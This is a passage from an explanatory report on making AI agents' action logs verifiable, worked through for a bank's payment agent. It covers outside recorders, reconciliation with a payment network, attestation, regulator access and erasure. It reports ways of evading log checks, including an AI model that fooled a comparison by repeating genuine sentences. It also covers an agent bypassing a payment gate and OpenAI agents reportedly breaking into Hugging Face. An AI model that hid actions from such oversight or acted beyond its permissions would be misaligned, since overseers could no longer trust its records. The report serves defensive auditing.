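The result of 64 out of 66 is the most convincing because nobody could have adjusted the rules to fit the records. The comparison also found real gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped calls, so these don't count as false alarms. Leniency in the rules doesn't explain the absence of false alarms, since the same rules flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared each one with the outside log of a different run. The result of 52 out of 56 is less convincing because the researchers' preregistered script couldn't read one harness's database properly and missed five omissions,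 which they found after correcting how it read the data.

Exemptions are necessary because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model, such as the output of a run's last tool call. In the 115 new records, the three exemptions the researchers named in advance left 37 false alarms, and those they added after seeing the records cut this to one. Exemptions can also hide alterations. In one of the four misses on the later harnesses, the comparison detected that someone had changed a failed test to a passed one, but an exemption for shortened outputs discarded the finding.

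The two misses among the 66 were an omission and a rewrite. The rewrite altered the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the outside log had only an exit code for it.

The researchers also gave another model the rules and the outside log and had it try to get an invented message past the comparison. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A stricter version, in which each real message can match only one entry, stopped this after a small repair. The stricter version also produced two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness.

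Tampering is harder to detect when the harness gives the model the same false information that it records. In 14 runs, the researchers inserted code to replace the output of any failing test with a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the outside log of the conversation contained the same false result. Checking the exit codes exposed the tampering in all 11 runs that had a failing test to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering. The bank's supervisor therefore needs evidence of what happened to the money as well as copies of the agent's messages.

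These tests covered fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with a single operator, so the detection rates may not carry over to payments. The overhead looks manageable. The recorder added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, largely because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The researchers estimate that storing only the necessary contents would take 1.08 times as much space as those records.

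### Reconciling the bank's log with the payment network

The bank already has a natural second writer in the payment network, which carries transfers between banks and keeps its own list of them. Suppose that all the suppliers have accounts at other banks, so every executed payment has to cross the network. The supervisor can then compare the two records as follows:

1. She writes down which accounts, period and fields the comparison covers before anyone sees the records.
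2. She gets the list of payments from the network. If it reaches her through the bank, it should carry the network's signature.
3. Her software matches each payment that the log lists as executed to one payment on the network's list, by identifier, payee's account, amount and currency. A network payment can match only one log entry, or the bank could cover a false entry by copying a genuine one.
4. She lists what is left over on each side.
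5. She sets aside the leftovers that fall under a written exemption, and counts them.
6. She investigates the rest, starting with payments that appear only on the network's list.

Suppose that on another day with the same totals, the log lists 960 executed payments and the network lists 961. The software matches 958 pairs and leaves the following:

| Payment | Bank's log | Network's list | Possible innocent explanation | Possible serious explanation |
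|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay-0212 | Executed, 1,250 euros | Nothing | The network will process it tomorrow | Someone invented the outcome, and the supplier has no money |
| pay-0655 | Executed, 480 euros | 4,800 euros | A fault in copying the amount into the log | Someone changed the log entry, or changed the payment after approval |
| pay-0731 | Error | 2,100 euros | The connection dropped after the network had accepted the payment | Someone mislabelled a payment to hide it |
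| No identifier | Nothing | 9,700 euros | A member of staff paid from the same account | The agent bypassed the gate, or the log lost both entries |

The totals differ by one, but four payments need an explanation. The most worrying is the payment that appears only on the network's list, which may have gone through without any check. It resembles the fourth email in Zhao's example because the network can show which account paid but not who gave the instruction. The bank can remove most of that doubt by giving the agent an account that nobody else can pay from.

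A payment that appears only in the log is usually less urgent. If the bank sends it at 16:59, the network may not list it until the next morning, so the supervisor can carry it over for a day. If the network still doesn't list it after that day, either the bank never sent it or the log entry is false.

The exemptions in step 5 need the same care as those in *Hearsay*. Some payments never cross the network because the payee has an account at the same bank. If the bank could exempt a payment by writing "internal transfer" in the log, it could exempt an invented payment the same way. Dai and colleagues had this problem with a draft exemption for blocks that contained certain phrases, and they replaced it because a forger could quote the phrases. The supervisor should instead exempt a payment only if the payee's account number belongs to the bank, and then check the payment against the bank's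 own ledger. The ledger is weaker evidence, since the bank keeps both the ledger and the log.

### A second record for refusals

Refused payments never reach the network, so a second record of them has to come from somewhere earlier in their path.

One option is a recorder directly in front of the gate. It writes down each proposal before passing it on and then writes down the gate's answer, including the final answer on payments that waited for a person. On the bank's usual day, the counts at each point should be:

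| Where the record comes from | What it contains | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder in front of the gate | Proposals | 1,000 |
| The same recorder | Final refusals | 36 |
| The same recorder | Final permissions | 964 |
| Payment network | Payments | 960 |

Four payments ended in an error, which accounts for the difference between 964 and 960. If the bank deleted ten refusals along with their attempt entries, the log would have 990 attempts and the recorder 1,000. If the bank instead relabelled ten refusals as errors, the log would have 26 refusals and the recorder 36.

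The recorder helps only if the team that runs the gate can't edit its record. An internal audit department could operate the recorder, but a supervisor who distrusts the whole bank would want the record to go straight to an outside party.

If the bank rents its model from a vendor, the vendor may already have a suitable record. Every tool call begins as a reply from the model, so the vendor's servers produce each proposal before the harness or gate can drop it. The vendor's record would therefore also include proposals that a filter in the harness removed before they reached the gate. Dai and colleagues retrieved one vendor's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to their own recording.

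A vendor's copies have limits as a second record. For the two harnesses the researchers added later, the same vendor returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers had fetched the first set within 24 hours, which suggests that the supervisor should arrange daily collection rather than wait for a dispute. The copies also don't include the gate's decision, and a bank that runs the model on its own machines has no vendor to ask.

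### Making the gate hard to bypass

Reconciliation finds a bypass only after the money has gone, so it is better to leave the agent no route around the gate. The bank's connector partly does this by holding the credentials for the payment system, but the bank still has to find out who else holds credentials for the same account. Staff may have online access, and an old program may upload batches of payments every Friday. If the agent got the password for either, it could make payments that the gate would not record.

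The machine that runs the agent should also connect to the outside only through the gate and the recorder. For their GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put the harness in a closed network compartment whose only exit was the recorder. No connection bypassed the recorder in any of the 84 runs. Before using the same arrangement in an earlier aider test, they checked that direct requests to the model and to the outside log's database failed. The bank could run a similar check every week by trying to send one cent from the agent's machine without going through the gate.

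Blocking every outbound connection has side effects. In that aider test, the harness could no longer download a file of model settings and fell back on a much lower output limit, so seven runs stopped after one call. The researchers set the limit by hand and repeated the test. At a bank, someone under time pressure might add a firewall exception instead, so the supervisor should review the list of exceptions.

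Sequence numbers let a reader who has only the log detect a dropped entry. The connector gives each payment instruction the next whole number and signs the number together with the payment. If the log has 411 and 413 but not 412, an entry is missing. The harness can't close the gap by renumbering because it doesn't have the connector's key. The connector also has to sign the day's final number. On the usual day it sends 964 instructions, including the four that fail, and without that signature a log ending at 960 would look complete. A payment that bypasses the connector gets no number and leaves no gap, so numbering works only if access to the credentials is also controlled.

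All of this assumes that the connector and gate run the software the bank claims they run. The supervisor can check this if they run on attested hardware. When such a machine starts a program, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The supervisor compares it with the hash of a version she has examined. The bank can also create the connector's payment key inside the protected part of the processor, so that only the examined program can use it. If the payment network then accepts only payments signed with that key, every payment it accepts has passed through a program known to write the log entry before sending the payment.

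Attestation shows which program started, but the program may have bugs, and every update needs a new review. The supervisor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have broken several of these processors, in some cases with physical access to the machine, which the bank always has. For executed payments, the network's list is probably enough without special hardware. The hardware is more useful for refusals, because outside parties may not see them.

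### Actions that neither record covers

Even if the log matches the payment network's records, it may leave out actions the agent took with other tools. An agent that can also send email could promise a supplier early payment or reveal another supplier's prices, and neither email would appear in the payment network's records. Zhao therefore wants a second writer for each class of action. The mail gateway can be the second writer for email. It is harder to find one for actions that change nothing outside the bank, such as reading a customer's file, because the only candidate may be a file server that the bank itself runs.

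Even a well-placed second writer records only what passes through it. If the agent persuades an employee to make a payment by hand, the network lists the payment but can't link it to the agent. If the bank and the operator of the second record agree to leave out the same payment, comparing the two records will show no difference. The only evidence may then be a complaint from a supplier who wasn't paid or a customer who notices an unexpected charge.

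The two records can also agree on a payment the bank didn't owe, since both would list the same payee and amount for a forged invoice.

### Recovered logs after the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators often have to start from whatever records survive. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, describes an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. A later timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers 9 to 13 July and more carefully describes about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover".

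The difference matters because a count of recovered actions doesn't show how many are missing, and the quoted passage doesn't estimate that number. The July disclosure also mentions "tens of thousands" of actions, which may be loose wording or mean that the log was never complete.

The company took the recovered actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It traced them to individual commands and compared them with its own platform logs, which came from its dataset-processing machines, its programming interface and other sources. As in the bank's reconciliation, two systems had recorded parts of the same events. A match makes an action much more credible. But an action that appears only in the platform logs may have been recorded in a part of the agent's log that was lost, and one that appears in neither would stay unknown.

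Help Net Security calculates that reading the logs by hand, at one action a minute, would take twelve days without a break. Hugging Face used AI models instead and reports that they did in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the data in-house. The model also deciphered most of the encrypted content. A supervisor who expects to analyse an agent's logs should probably test a suitable model before she needs it. Given how far the models in *Hearsay* overrated their evidence, she should also check the resulting timeline against a second set of records, as Hugging Face did.

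Outsiders who wanted to examine the agents' side of the incident needed OpenAI's cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, but readers outside OpenAI have to rely on the investigators for that assurance.

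## Giving a regulator detailed records the firm cannot edit

Hourly checkpoints let the regulator detect a rewritten log, but they don't contain the log's entries. To judge whether the agent should have paid Müller Druck, she has to read the entries for that payment. The bank has reasons to be careful about sharing entries. They include account numbers and the names of employees and suppliers, and a year of them would show a competitor what the bank pays for everything it buys.

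### Three routes to the contents

The bank can send a copy of every entry to someone outside the bank, disclose entries when the regulator asks for them, or let the regulator read the log at its offices.

| Route | Who could edit | Who can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous copy to the regulator or a custodian | The bank, until the copy leaves; then the recipient, who can't forge the gate's signatures | The recipient reads everything, unless the bank encrypts it | Guarding a second complete store |
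| Disclosure on request | The bank, but earlier checkpoints expose the change | The regulator, and only the entries she requests | Staff time for each request |
| Inspection at the bank | The bank, which runs the machines | The inspector, during the visit | Days of work by specialists |

Copying entries to the regulator continuously protects them soonest, because the bank loses control of each one within seconds. Storage is cheap, since at one megabyte per bank per working day, a regulator with 100 banks would collect about 25 gigabytes a year. Protecting the account numbers in those entries would cost far more, and a regulator that held every entry could expect blame for each fraud it missed in them.

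An independent custodian avoids some of this. In Emirdag's draft, the custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent, and an auditor or regulator can verify a record without the firm's cooperation. The custodian doesn't need to read the records' contents, because the data that link one record to the next are kept separate. It can still tell from the times and sequence numbers how busy the agent is. The firm also removes sensitive fields before it signs a record, so a regulator who wanted to know the payee might have to ask the bank.

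Inspection suits material that can't leave the building, such as reasoning text that a vendor's contract restricts. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which gives an idea of the effort. An inspector who reads the log on the bank's screen sees only what the bank's software displays, so she should bring the checkpoints and her own checking software on a laptop.

Disclosure on request is probably the best default for the bank. But the bank can withhold requested records, so someone outside it should also hold an encrypted copy.

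### SEC Rule 17a-4

American securities law has dealt with similar questions for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how they must preserve their records. It used to require write-once storage for all electronic records. The amended text in the Federal Register (2022) gives firms a choice between two kinds of system:

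- one that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, so that the original can be re-created;
- one that keeps the records only in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase.

Firms had to comply by 3 May 2023. With an audit trail, a firm may edit its records as long as the original survives. The rule doesn't require hashes or a commitment held outside the firm, so an examiner might find no evidence of tampering if an administrator altered both a record and its trail. The SEC argued that the option was practical because firms can often configure their existing systems to keep such a trail. It considered abolishing write-once storage altogether but decided against it because of the cost to smaller firms.

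The rule is more useful as a precedent for access. Someone must sign an undertaking to provide the records if the firm fails to. This previously had to be an outside party, but according to the SEC staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), an executive officer may now sign instead if the officer can access the records directly or through a specialist who reports to the officer. The officer can appoint up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible.

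Using an officer costs a small firm nothing extra, but a regulator who distrusts the firm's management gains little from another promise by that management. An unaffiliated third party would be better for the bank's log, and would need the decryption keys as well as the files.

Firms that keep records on a cloud provider's servers need an undertaking from the provider too. In the version written for such services, the provider promises to help the SEC access the records and not to impede it, and makes a similar promise to a trustee who liquidates the firm. This version is available only if the firm can access the records without the provider's help, including help decrypting them. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, wants the SEC to drop the requirement and reports that some providers refuse to sign. The bank should therefore get any such promise before it chooses a provider.

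Broker-dealers must also be able to produce each record in both a human-readable form and a reasonably usable electronic format. The bank would have to send the exact bytes for hashing along with a readable version. The regulator's software should generate its own readable version from those bytes, in case the bank's version doesn't match them.

ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that two recordkeeping proposals are on the SEC's agenda for October 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer, the proposal for broker-dealers would clarify the rule's "business as such" standard, which determines which communications broker-dealers must keep. It concerns the scope of the rule rather than the choice between an audit trail and write-once storage.

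### What authorities can ask for under the AI Act

Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a competent authority access to the system's automatic logs after a reasoned request, as far as the provider controls them. Article 26 gives deployers a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Article 21 sets no deadline and doesn't require proof that the logs are unaltered. It is in the same part of the Act as Articles 12, 19 and 26, so it follows their postponed timetable.

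Article 78, on confidentiality, has applied since August 2025. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must secure what they collect and delete it when they no longer need it.

This makes a continuous, readable copy hard to justify under the Act, because most of the entries would never be relevant to any investigation. Requests for particular entries are much easier to justify. If a bank objects that payments drawn at random can't be strictly necessary because nobody suspects them of anything, the regulator could reply that a random sample is the least data from which she can estimate how often the agent errs. She can also delete the contents after an inquiry and keep the checkpoints, which contain no names or amounts, so deletion is less of a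 problem than it looks.

Article 78 also allows a form of on-site inspection. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervising authority can see it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

### A request for three entries out of 2,000

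Suppose the regulator has received a complaint about the 4,800-euro payment to Müller Druck on 5 October. She already has the gate's public key and the bank's checkpoint from that evening, which gives a count of 2,000 entries and a root.

1. She chooses the entries herself, because the bank would naturally prefer to show its best ones. She asks for 833 and 841, the attempt and outcome for the disputed payment, and has her own software draw a third at random, which turns out to be 1,307.
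2. She sends the bank the three numbers and a deadline of two working days.
3. The bank returns the exact bytes of each entry, any keys needed to read them, and an inclusion proof, the few hashes that connect an entry to the root.
4. Her software recomputes the root from each entry and its proof, compares it with the root in her checkpoint, and checks the gate's signatures.
5. She reads the contents and compares them with the rules in force that day.
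6. She asks about anything that the entries mention but the bank hasn't sent.

The three entries take up about 1,500 bytes and their proofs at most 1,056, so the whole reply would fit into a short email. Her software has to compute no more than 36 hashes. Suppose all three entries match the root:

| Entry | Contents | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| 833 | Proposal to pay Müller Druck 480,000 cents | None |
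| 841 | Rules version 12, Keller's approval, payment executed | Does the payment network list the same payee and amount? |
| 1,307 | Proposal to pay another supplier, pay-0654 | What was the outcome? |

The bank answers the last question with entry 1,310, which records a refusal by rule, and that entry's proof. If the bank answered that there was no outcome, she would have found either an open attempt or a missing entry. In a serious case she can ask for the whole day's entries, which total only a megabyte.

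If an entry doesn't match, the regulator should first ask the bank to resend the original bytes, since a program may have reformatted them. A second mismatch means the bank can't produce the entry it committed to.

Kamimura describes an "evidence pack" for such replies. It contains the events, receipts from the transparency service, a list of contents with checksums, the results of a completeness check, and public keys for the signatures. A forger could sign false entries with a new key and put the matching public key in the pack, so the regulator should check the signatures with the key she received when the agent started work. She should also match attempts to outcomes with her own software.

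### Sampling a month of payments

Three entries can settle a complaint but say little about the agent's usual conduct. Suppose that it also works at weekends, and so makes 28,800 payments in a 30-day month. The regulator draws 300 of them at random, compares each with the rules and the approval records, and finds no fault. If 1% of all the payments were faulty, the chance of this would be about

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

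or just under 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. If she finds one faulty payment among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A sample of 300 payments would support nearly the same conclusion if the month had 288,000 payments instead of 28,800. But 1% of 28,800 is 288, so a couple of hundred payments could be bad even if the sample is clean. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a clean sample of nearly 3,000. A sample will also usually miss a single large fraud, so she should check every payment above, say, 50,000 euros and sample the rest.

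She has to decide what counts as a fault before she looks, and she needs a list of payments to sample from, preferably the payment network's. If she has only the log, she can draw entry numbers and discard those that don't record an executed payment. Since 960 of every 2,000 entries record one, she would need about 625 draws to get 300 payments.

The bank must not learn which payments the regulator will examine until she has the month's checkpoints, or it could take special care over those payments. The bank may also suspect that she chose them deliberately. To address this, she can choose a long random number before the month begins and give the bank its hash. Once she has the checkpoints, she reveals the number, and both sides use it to generate the same sample.

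### Hiding some of the fields

The regulator needs to see only the result field for each of the 325 discarded draws. Selective disclosure lets the bank show her that field and prove that it belongs to the committed log while hiding the rest of the entry. The bank could hash each field separately and send hashes in place of the hidden values, but a plain hash often does not conceal the value.

The four-entry log with the toy hash shows why. To prove entry 2, the bank sent the supervisor the leaf of entry 1, which was 77, without the entry itself. But she knows how the codes work. An entry about payment 1 can only be 11, 21, 31 or 41, and their leaves are 77, 50, 23 and 93 respectively. She can therefore work out that entry 1 is 11, which records the proposal.

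SHA-256 has the same problem, because someone can hash each guess and compare the result without reversing the function. If a hidden amount is at most 10,000 euros, there are a million possible values in cents, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in a few seconds.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that the bank joins to the data before hashing. If the bank gives entry 1 a salt of 58 in place of the zero, its leaf becomes $3 \times 58 + 7 \times 11 = 251$, which leaves a remainder of 57. The supervisor can no longer tell what the entry is, because an entry of 21 with a salt of 67 also gives 57. (With the toy function, the bank could exploit this and later claim that the entry was 21. With SHA-256 nobody can feasibly find a second salt and value that fit, so the bank can hide a value but can't change it.)

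In the real log, each field $k$ has its own salt $s_k$, and its hash is

$$f_k = H(s_k \parallel \text{name}_k \parallel \text{value}_k).$$

The leaf in the tree is the hash of all the $f_k$ together. To show only the result from an entry with twelve fields, the bank sends that field's value and salt, the hashes of the other eleven fields and the inclusion proof. The regulator rebuilds the leaf and then the root. Salts of 16 bytes add 192 bytes to each entry and less than 0.4 megabytes a day to the log. Each field needs a different salt, because revealing one field would otherwise reveal the salt for all of them and let her guess the hidden values. SD-JWT, an IETF format for digital credentials, uses the same method.

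Some designs for agent records omit salts. Under Emirdag's draft, a firm that removes a field adds a "redaction receipt" with the field's name, the hash of the original value, the policy behind the removal and the time. The receipt has no place for a salt, so anyone who can read it could recover a short value, such as an amount, by hashing possible values until one matches. Kamimura suggests access controls, rate limits and limited retention against such guessing. These help against a stranger who has to query the log, but not against someone who already has a copy of the hashes.

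### A key for each event

Bindschaedler and colleagues handle disclosure with encryption. Their recorder encrypts the content of every event under a separate key, which it computes with HKDF, a standard one-way function for deriving keys. A master secret gives a key $K_t$ for each batch $t$, and the batch key gives a key for each event $i$:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i).$$

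To disclose three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three event keys. The auditor decrypts those events and checks the text against the hashes in the committed records. The three keys can't decrypt any other event, because nobody can derive the batch key from an event key.

However, anyone who gets the batch key can derive every event key in the batch. In batches of 100, entries 833 and 841 fall into the ninth batch and entry 1,307 into the fourteenth. If a court ordered the bank to surrender those two batch keys, the recipient could read 200 entries instead of three. The researchers acknowledge this limit and claim selective disclosure only for cooperative audits.

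The bank could instead generate an unrelated random key for each entry. The keys for 2,000 entries a day would take up 64,000 bytes. There would then be no batch key for a court to demand. The court could still order the bank to hand over all 2,000 keys, but the bank could contest an order that named 1,997 irrelevant entries. However, the bank would have to back up many keys instead of one.

### Proving compliance without showing the payments

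The regulator may not need to see the payments if the bank can prove that they followed the rules. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Some versions rely on random questions that a dishonest prover could answer correctly only half the time, so the chance of it answering 20 in a row correctly is below one in a million. The prover can also derive the questions from a hash, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

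Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed using these proofs to hold automated decisions to account. At the bank, their method would work roughly like this:

1. Before the month begins, the bank commits to its payment rules by giving the regulator a hash or similar fingerprint of them.
2. For each proposal, it commits to the details and to the gate's decision.
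3. It adds a proof that the committed rules, applied to the committed details, lead to that decision.

The regulator then knows that the bank fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to every supplier. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. The bank doesn't have to publish the rules, which matters because fraudsters could exploit them.

The method can't show that the rules are good or that an invoice is genuine. It covers only proposals the bank has committed to, and it needs rules that a program can apply. For payments referred to Keller, the bank could prove that she signed an approval for the right amount, but not that she had good reason to.

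Researchers have since built parts of this. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret surveillance orders by US courts, in which judges, police and companies post commitments and proofs in public while the orders stay sealed. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Checking a payment against a limit and a list of payees takes far less computation than running a language model, so proofs for the bank's fixed rules look feasible. Proofs for agent logs are still mostly a plan. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest proving that a hidden event is in the log and matched a policy, but leave this to future work.

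For now the bank is better off with salted fields and sampling, which both its staff and the regulator's can understand. A zero-knowledge system may contain a programming error that causes it to accept false proofs, and few regulators employ anyone who could find the error.

### Erasing personal data

Suppose Keller leaves the bank and later asks it to delete her name. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that a firm has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims. The bank can probably refuse while such a duty covers its payment records, but the duty eventually ends. If the bank then deletes entry 841, it breaks the hash chain.

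Kodathala's gateway deals with this by leaving the encrypted content out of the hash chain. Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, so the chain still verifies after the encrypted content is deleted. After the retention period, the gateway deletes that content from old rows, marks the rows as redacted and logs the redaction as a new entry. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, although the term usually means destroying the key rather than the encrypted data.

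Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including old backups and anything a custodian holds. It works only if the key can't be computed again. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event key in their scheme achieves nothing while the batch key exists, so the operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. Destroying the batch key would also erase the other 99 events. Since the batch key is derived from the master secret, anyone who still has that secret can recompute it. Using an unrelated random key for each entry avoids these problems.

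The bank also has to destroy the salts. If the log keeps an unsalted hash of the approver's name, anyone with a staff list of 500 names can identify Keller in an instant by hashing each name. Anyone who has the salt can do the same with a salted hash.

European data protection authorities accept this kind of erasure only in part. Their most relevant guidance concerns blockchains, where the same conflict arises. In 2018 the French authority, CNIL, said that destroying the key to encrypted data, or the secret behind a keyed hash, makes the data practically inaccessible and comes close to the effect of erasure. In draft guidelines issued in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said that encrypted and hashed personal data generally remain personal data. It expects firms to design their systems so that deleting the data held off the chain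 leaves only anonymous data on it.

A salted hash whose salt and content have been deleted has a good chance of meeting that test, but the surrounding data may not. The entry's time and payment identifier could still point to Keller if the staff rota shows that she was the only approver on duty. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. That ruling might help a custodian who holds only encrypted entries more than it helps the bank. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the law.

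Emirdag's draft leaves erasure to the custodian but also forbids the custodian to delete any record from the chain. A bank using such a service should therefore encrypt personal data before sending it and keep control of the keys.

### When disclosure fails

The bank can refuse to produce entry 841 and blame a disk fault, and the regulator can't recover the entry's contents from the checkpoint. She should therefore announce in advance what happens if the bank fails to produce an entry. For example, she could say that she will treat a payment as unapproved if the bank can't produce the approval within ten days.

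An encrypted copy held by a custodian removes most of the bank's power to withhold records, if someone other than the bank can decrypt it. The bank could split each entry's decryption key into three shares, held by the bank, its auditor and the custodian, so that any two shares can rebuild the key. The auditor and the custodian could then open an entry together against the bank's wishes, but neither could read it alone. The key could still be rebuilt if one share were lost, so erasing an entry would require at least two holders to destroy their shares.

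Nobody can tell whether an encrypted file contains the real entry without decrypting it. The auditor and the custodian should therefore decrypt a few random entries each month and compare their hashes with the committed log. This would also reveal lost keys while the bank still had the originals.

Redaction can hide the evidence needed to settle a dispute. If Keller says that the screen showed her 480 euros, the bank could disclose all of entry 841 except the text on her screen, and its proof would still be valid. The bank and the regulator should agree before launch on fields that the bank may never hide, such as the payee, amount, result, rule version and approval. Emirdag's draft, by contrast, requires at least one redaction receipt in every payment record without specifying which field the firm should remove. If a field is truly confidential, an outside auditor could read it and tell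 the regulator whether it bears on the dispute.

Regulators also have data breaches. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told Congress that intruders had gained access to staff emails containing sensitive information about the banks' finances. If a regulator had requested only three log entries, a similar break-in would expose only those three, or none if the regulator had deleted them after closing the case.

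The regulator may also lack the staff to read the records she is entitled to see. If checking a payment takes five minutes, checking a monthly sample of 300 payments from each of 100 banks takes 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time. Software can check the hashes, compare each amount with its approval and reapply the rules, so that staff read only the exceptions and a few ordinary payments as a control. Sampling each bank once a quarter would reduce the manual work to about five people, but a faulty gate might then go unnoticed for three months.
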